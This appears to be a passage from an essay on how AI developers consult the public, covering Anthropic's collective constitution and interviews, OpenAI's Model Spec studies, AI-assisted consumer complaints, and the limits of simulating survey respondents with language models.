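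*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring softens that by letting the smaller group block a statement, but blocking doesn't help people who want to add one. If 20 of the 1,002 participants had a need that nobody else understood, their statement would have failed, and they would have been too few to form their own voting group.

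About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public emphasized impartiality more and asked for the model to be accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution had not specifically mentioned. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

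These were research models, so the public's input had not yet changed a product. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024), the company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Most participants presumably had no disability. A minority can benefit from a consultation when other people recognise its needs. This is less likely for needs that others have never heard of.

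### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a specification for its models, called the Model Spec. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of its wording, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes another study, from August 2025, with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. Around a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

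Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

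OpenAI's researchers and, separately, an AI system proposed changes based on these disagreements. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rules on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling its participants on some points. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt has no reason to think about what happens if a campaign uses the same permission to send a million tailored messages. But the company could have asked the participants whether that argument changed their minds. It acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them.

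Participants also rated ready-made criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid, and could add their own. In January 2026 OpenAI released about 15,000 criteria, some ready-made and some written by participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents them in two sets. The full set includes criteria that contradict each other, while the core set keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, which the researchers say often reflect participants' dominant views. Participants didn't see the criteria that others had written, so if one person wrote a criterion about a danger that everyone else had missed, only she could rate it. The full set is therefore better for learning about unexpected harms, although the core set is much easier to train on.

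### What rankings can miss

People can only rank what researchers show them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that when a model writes all the candidate answers, they tend to be so alike that rankings miss the main ways in which people's values differ around the world. If four answers all advise a young woman to put her own career first, she can't use a ranking to say that her parents should come first. The paper's remedy is to prompt the model for deliberately varied answers, a method used to collect 233,319 comparisons from five countries.

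Researchers can also let participants choose the subject. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 models, and collected detailed feedback on the answers. In a live conversation, participants can raise subjects the researchers did not plan, which makes it a little more like a complaint.

### Two very large consultations

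In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed about AI by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever, and The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls the claim plausible.

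The interview sample is large but not representative. All the participants were Claude users who chose to be interviewed. Around 23,000 lived in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which has more than three times North America's population. The interviewer also asked about hopes before it asked about worries. Anthropic acknowledges that users who already find AI valuable may dwell on the positives.

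The interviews were still a good way to find out why people wanted things, because the interviewer could ask follow-up questions, which a thumbs-up button doesn't allow. Many participants began by asking for help with work and, when asked what that would make possible, said they wanted more time with their families. The next steps Anthropic lists are mostly more research, starting with a study of whether Claude improves people's lives over time, so participants can't easily tell what difference they made.

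In a separate survey, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who never use AI. Anthropic (2026), which commissioned the survey, reports that 64 per cent worried about AI taking jobs. The figure was 54 per cent among people who used AI at work every day and 70 per cent among those who did not use it at all. The gap was just as wide for the fear that people will become unable to think for themselves, which was shared by 46 per cent of daily users at work and 62 per cent of people who never used AI at work. A company that consulted only its keenest users would therefore underestimate how common both worries are.

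The survey's margin of error of 0.6 percentage points accounts only for random sampling error. Its participants came from an online panel, which excluded people who lack internet access or refuse to join panels. YouGov weighted the answers by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity, but weighting leaves the same gap that quotas leave in a citizens' panel.

### Being asked without being obeyed

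In all of these exercises, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) classed consultation without a guarantee of influence as tokenism. Anthropic's own survey suggests many people would share her suspicion. Only 15 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43 per cent who said they trusted independent experts.

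Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, explain why this wrongs people as well as missing a chance to improve the product. People affected by a system are owed a say because that is part of treating them as equals, and a developer who asks for their views but doesn't seriously consider them hasn't given them a say. The developer must be willing to take their needs into account and must show them that it is willing.

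Wielinga and Buijsman describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues that suggests people value this. An algorithm divided goods among members of a group. People did not think it fairer when its rules were explained, but they did when they could discuss and change the result, even though 80 per cent of the groups left it unchanged. A company could misuse this finding by offering just enough discussion to make people feel better about a decision it has already made. But the groups in the experiment had the power to change the division, and a company's claim to have listened is hard to believe if its participants lack that power.

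In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving the US public some of that power. After three months of training, a representative group of 100 randomly selected citizens would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. Developers could decline to use any of the three, but would then lose access to federal contracts that required one.

That is a much stronger incentive than a company's promise to listen. But the citizens would still choose from texts written mostly by AI developers and research organisations. Members of the public could submit a text too if they collected 100,000 signatures, which is feasible for an organised group but not for frightened couriers. Two years of service would also put off many of the people Frazier wants to represent, unless the pay and childcare were generous. Affected people outside the United States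 would have no vote.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for an assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI developers and national governments. Independence would stop a company from shelving an unwelcome report, but someone with power would still have to carry out the assembly's decisions.

Ireland found a good way to combine a small panel with a vote open to the whole electorate. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum. People who would never have joined the assembly could have rejected its recommendation. A company could not hold a referendum on each of the thousands of choices in a chatbot's specification, but it could at least put the most contested ones to a fresh random sample of people and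 publish the result before deciding.

### Can AI help quiet people to complain?

Another approach is to help people make their own complaints, which chatbots already do on a large scale. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They estimate that by late 2024 people were writing about 18 per cent of the text with AI. Their method compares word frequencies across many complaints, so it can't reliably identify which individual complaints were written with AI.

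Adoption was higher in areas with less education (19.9 per cent) than in areas with more (17.4 per cent), but lower in rural areas (10.9 per cent) than in urban ones (18.2 per cent). The education figures are encouraging, because difficulty writing a formal letter is one reason people don't claim.

But a high share of AI writing doesn't show that more people are complaining. Suppose group B sends 40 complaints, and then 20 people start using AI to write theirs. If those 20 would have complained anyway, the total stays at 40 and AI has written half of it. If they would otherwise have said nothing, the total rises to 60 and AI has written only a third, a smaller share even though more people complained.

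AI help seems to improve a complainant's chances. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin studied more than a million complaints made to the same bureau from 2015 to 2024, using software that detects AI writing. Complaints written with AI were more likely to win relief, meaning money or another remedy such as a corrected record. People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the study used a statistical method intended to separate the effect of the writing from differences between the people. In the study's experiments, AI also made complaints clearer and more persuasive.

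They conclude that wider access to AI could reduce disparities among consumers. That is plausible for people who already complain but write badly. For everyone else, the effect depends on who uses the help. If AI raised the complaint propensity by half in both of our groups, from 20 to 30 per cent in A and from 4 to 6 per cent in B, the developer would receive 150 complaints from A and 60 from B. There would be more complaints, but they would be just as unrepresentative. The distortion shrinks only if the propensity rises proportionally more in B.

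Firms may also start to treat fluent letters as the norm and take less notice of clumsy ones, which would hurt people who can't or won't use a chatbot. And AI can't help someone claim for a harm she hasn't recognized unless she describes her problem to it. A woman who asks a chatbot why her benefit fell might learn that she has grounds for an appeal, but she won't ask if she has put the cut down to bad luck.

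A trial could settle much of this. A regulator with a list of fraud victims, like those Raval had, could offer writing help to a random half of them. If complaints per victim rose most in the areas that usually send the fewest, the help would be narrowing the gap between areas.

### Simulated respondents

Simulating people's answers is cheaper than asking them. A researcher can instruct a language model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old Hispanic cleaner in Texas, and repeat this for thousands of invented people in an afternoon. Simulated respondents never refuse to take part and don't risk losing a job by answering.

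Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, explain why simulated answers may be systematically wrong. Most writing on the internet doesn't state who wrote it, and when a text mentions a blind person, the author is often sighted. A model asked to answer as a blind person may therefore give a sighted person's idea of blindness, which they call misportrayal. Models also learn to produce likely answers, so a thousand simulated blind people will differ from each other less than a thousand real ones do, which they call flattening.

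The researchers compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities and found evidence of both problems. Some changes reduced the problems, such as giving the simulated person a name typical of a group instead of a group label, or making the model's answers more random, but none eliminated them. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the misportrayal comes from the training text, so making models more capable won't necessarily fix it.

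Flattening is especially bad for finding complaints. If a scheduling system has hurt 3 per cent of cleaners in some unusual way, a simulation that repeats the typical cleaner's answer a thousand times will never reveal it.

The best evidence for simulation comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), for which Park, Zou and colleagues first had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions as that person. On a long-running social survey, the simulations gave the same answers as the real participants about 69 per cent of the time. When asked again two weeks later, the participants repeated their own answers only 81 per cent of the time. The simulations were therefore 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves, compared with 71 per cent for simulations based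 on demographic facts alone. The interviews also reduced the differences in accuracy between racial and political groups.

This impressive result is a reason to ask more people. The simulations were good because real participants had each given two hours of their time, and people willing to do that are not the silent people a developer most needs to hear from.

Later work gives more reason for caution. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) built simulations of individual Americans from long questionnaires and compared them with the same people across 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and her simulation's was only about 0.2 on average, and the simulations' answers varied less than the people's. The simulations were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If that pattern holds generally,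 simulation works worst for many of the people who are least likely to complain.

### Can a simulation object to something new?

Replacing complaints with simulated ones has a more basic problem than inaccuracy. A real complaint is valuable because it can report a harm that nobody on the development team imagined. A simulated complaint can draw only on what the model has learned or been given. Using it to check an AI system is circular, particularly if the same model, or one trained on similar data, helped to build that system.

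Suppose a language model had been trained on everything written before asbestosis became an acknowledged disease. If asked to answer as one of the shipyard workers, with ten years in the job, it would probably have generated something like "Of course I'm short of breath." That answer would have accurately reflected the workers' resignation without revealing the disease.

The objection is weaker when the knowledge already exists but the developer has overlooked it. A model trained on thousands of posts by couriers may well mention that they can't leave a bicycle outside certain buildings. Engineers who have never read those posts could learn this from a simulated courier. The simulated claim is poor evidence by itself, but the engineers can check it with real couriers, so it doesn't matter much for this purpose whether the simulation is representative.

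Defenders of simulation can also reply that researchers can test for circularity by comparing the model's answers with those of real people, as Park and his co-authors did, and then use the model only where it does well. This works for people whose answers researchers can get, but not for people who never answer, because there is nothing to compare the simulation with. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 10 per cent of the 300 claimants who returned the agency's questionnaire were underpaid, and then predicts 10 per cent for the other 700 as well. If the true figure for the second group is 30 per cent, researchers could not detect the error from the model's success with the first.

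The agency could run a stricter test by building its simulation from the people who replied by post and testing it on the 70 whom interviewers had to visit. If the model predicted 30 per cent for these reluctant people, the agency would have some reason to trust it about the few whom nobody could reach. It might still fail for them, since people who turn an interviewer away may differ from those who let her in. Even this test is impossible for people born in 2250.

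Hitzig and colleagues tested their predictions partly on new people. They used the criteria and participants' ratings of them to score fresh answers, then asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not been in the original study, to rank those answers. The scores predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60 per cent of the time, and the group's combined order about 75 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore predict the preferences of its users as a whole fairly well and still know little about those of a particular user who is in trouble.

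### Who speaks for the silent majority?

Politicians simulated the responses of silent people long before language models did. On 3 November 1969, President Richard Nixon asked "the great silent majority of my fellow Americans" to support his policy on the Vietnam War. The White House received tens of thousands of supportive telegrams and letters, which Nixon showed to reporters. Thirty years later, former aide Alexander Butterfield testified that he had arranged for many of them in advance.

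The claim may still have been right. In a Gallup telephone poll just after the speech, about three-quarters of those who had heard it approved. Unlike the telegrams, the poll was evidence, because its answers could have gone against Nixon. The silence of people who hadn't protested wasn't evidence either, because people stay silent for many reasons and either side could have claimed them as supporters.

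Campaigners about AI make similar claims, and the YouGov survey allows a rough check on some of them. A lobbyist who says that only activists want the government to regulate AI is wrong about Americans, since 71 per cent of those surveyed for Anthropic said the government should be involved in AI's development and regulation. There is also little support for a campaigner's claim that slowing AI down is most people's priority, since only 27 per cent put it among their top three measures. More than half might still favour a slowdown if asked about that alone, so the campaigner could fairly ask for another survey.

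She could also reply that the survey missed the people she speaks for, such as children under 16 or adults without the internet. That may be true, but then she should be able to name some of them, explain how she found out what they want, and say which answers from them would have changed her mind.
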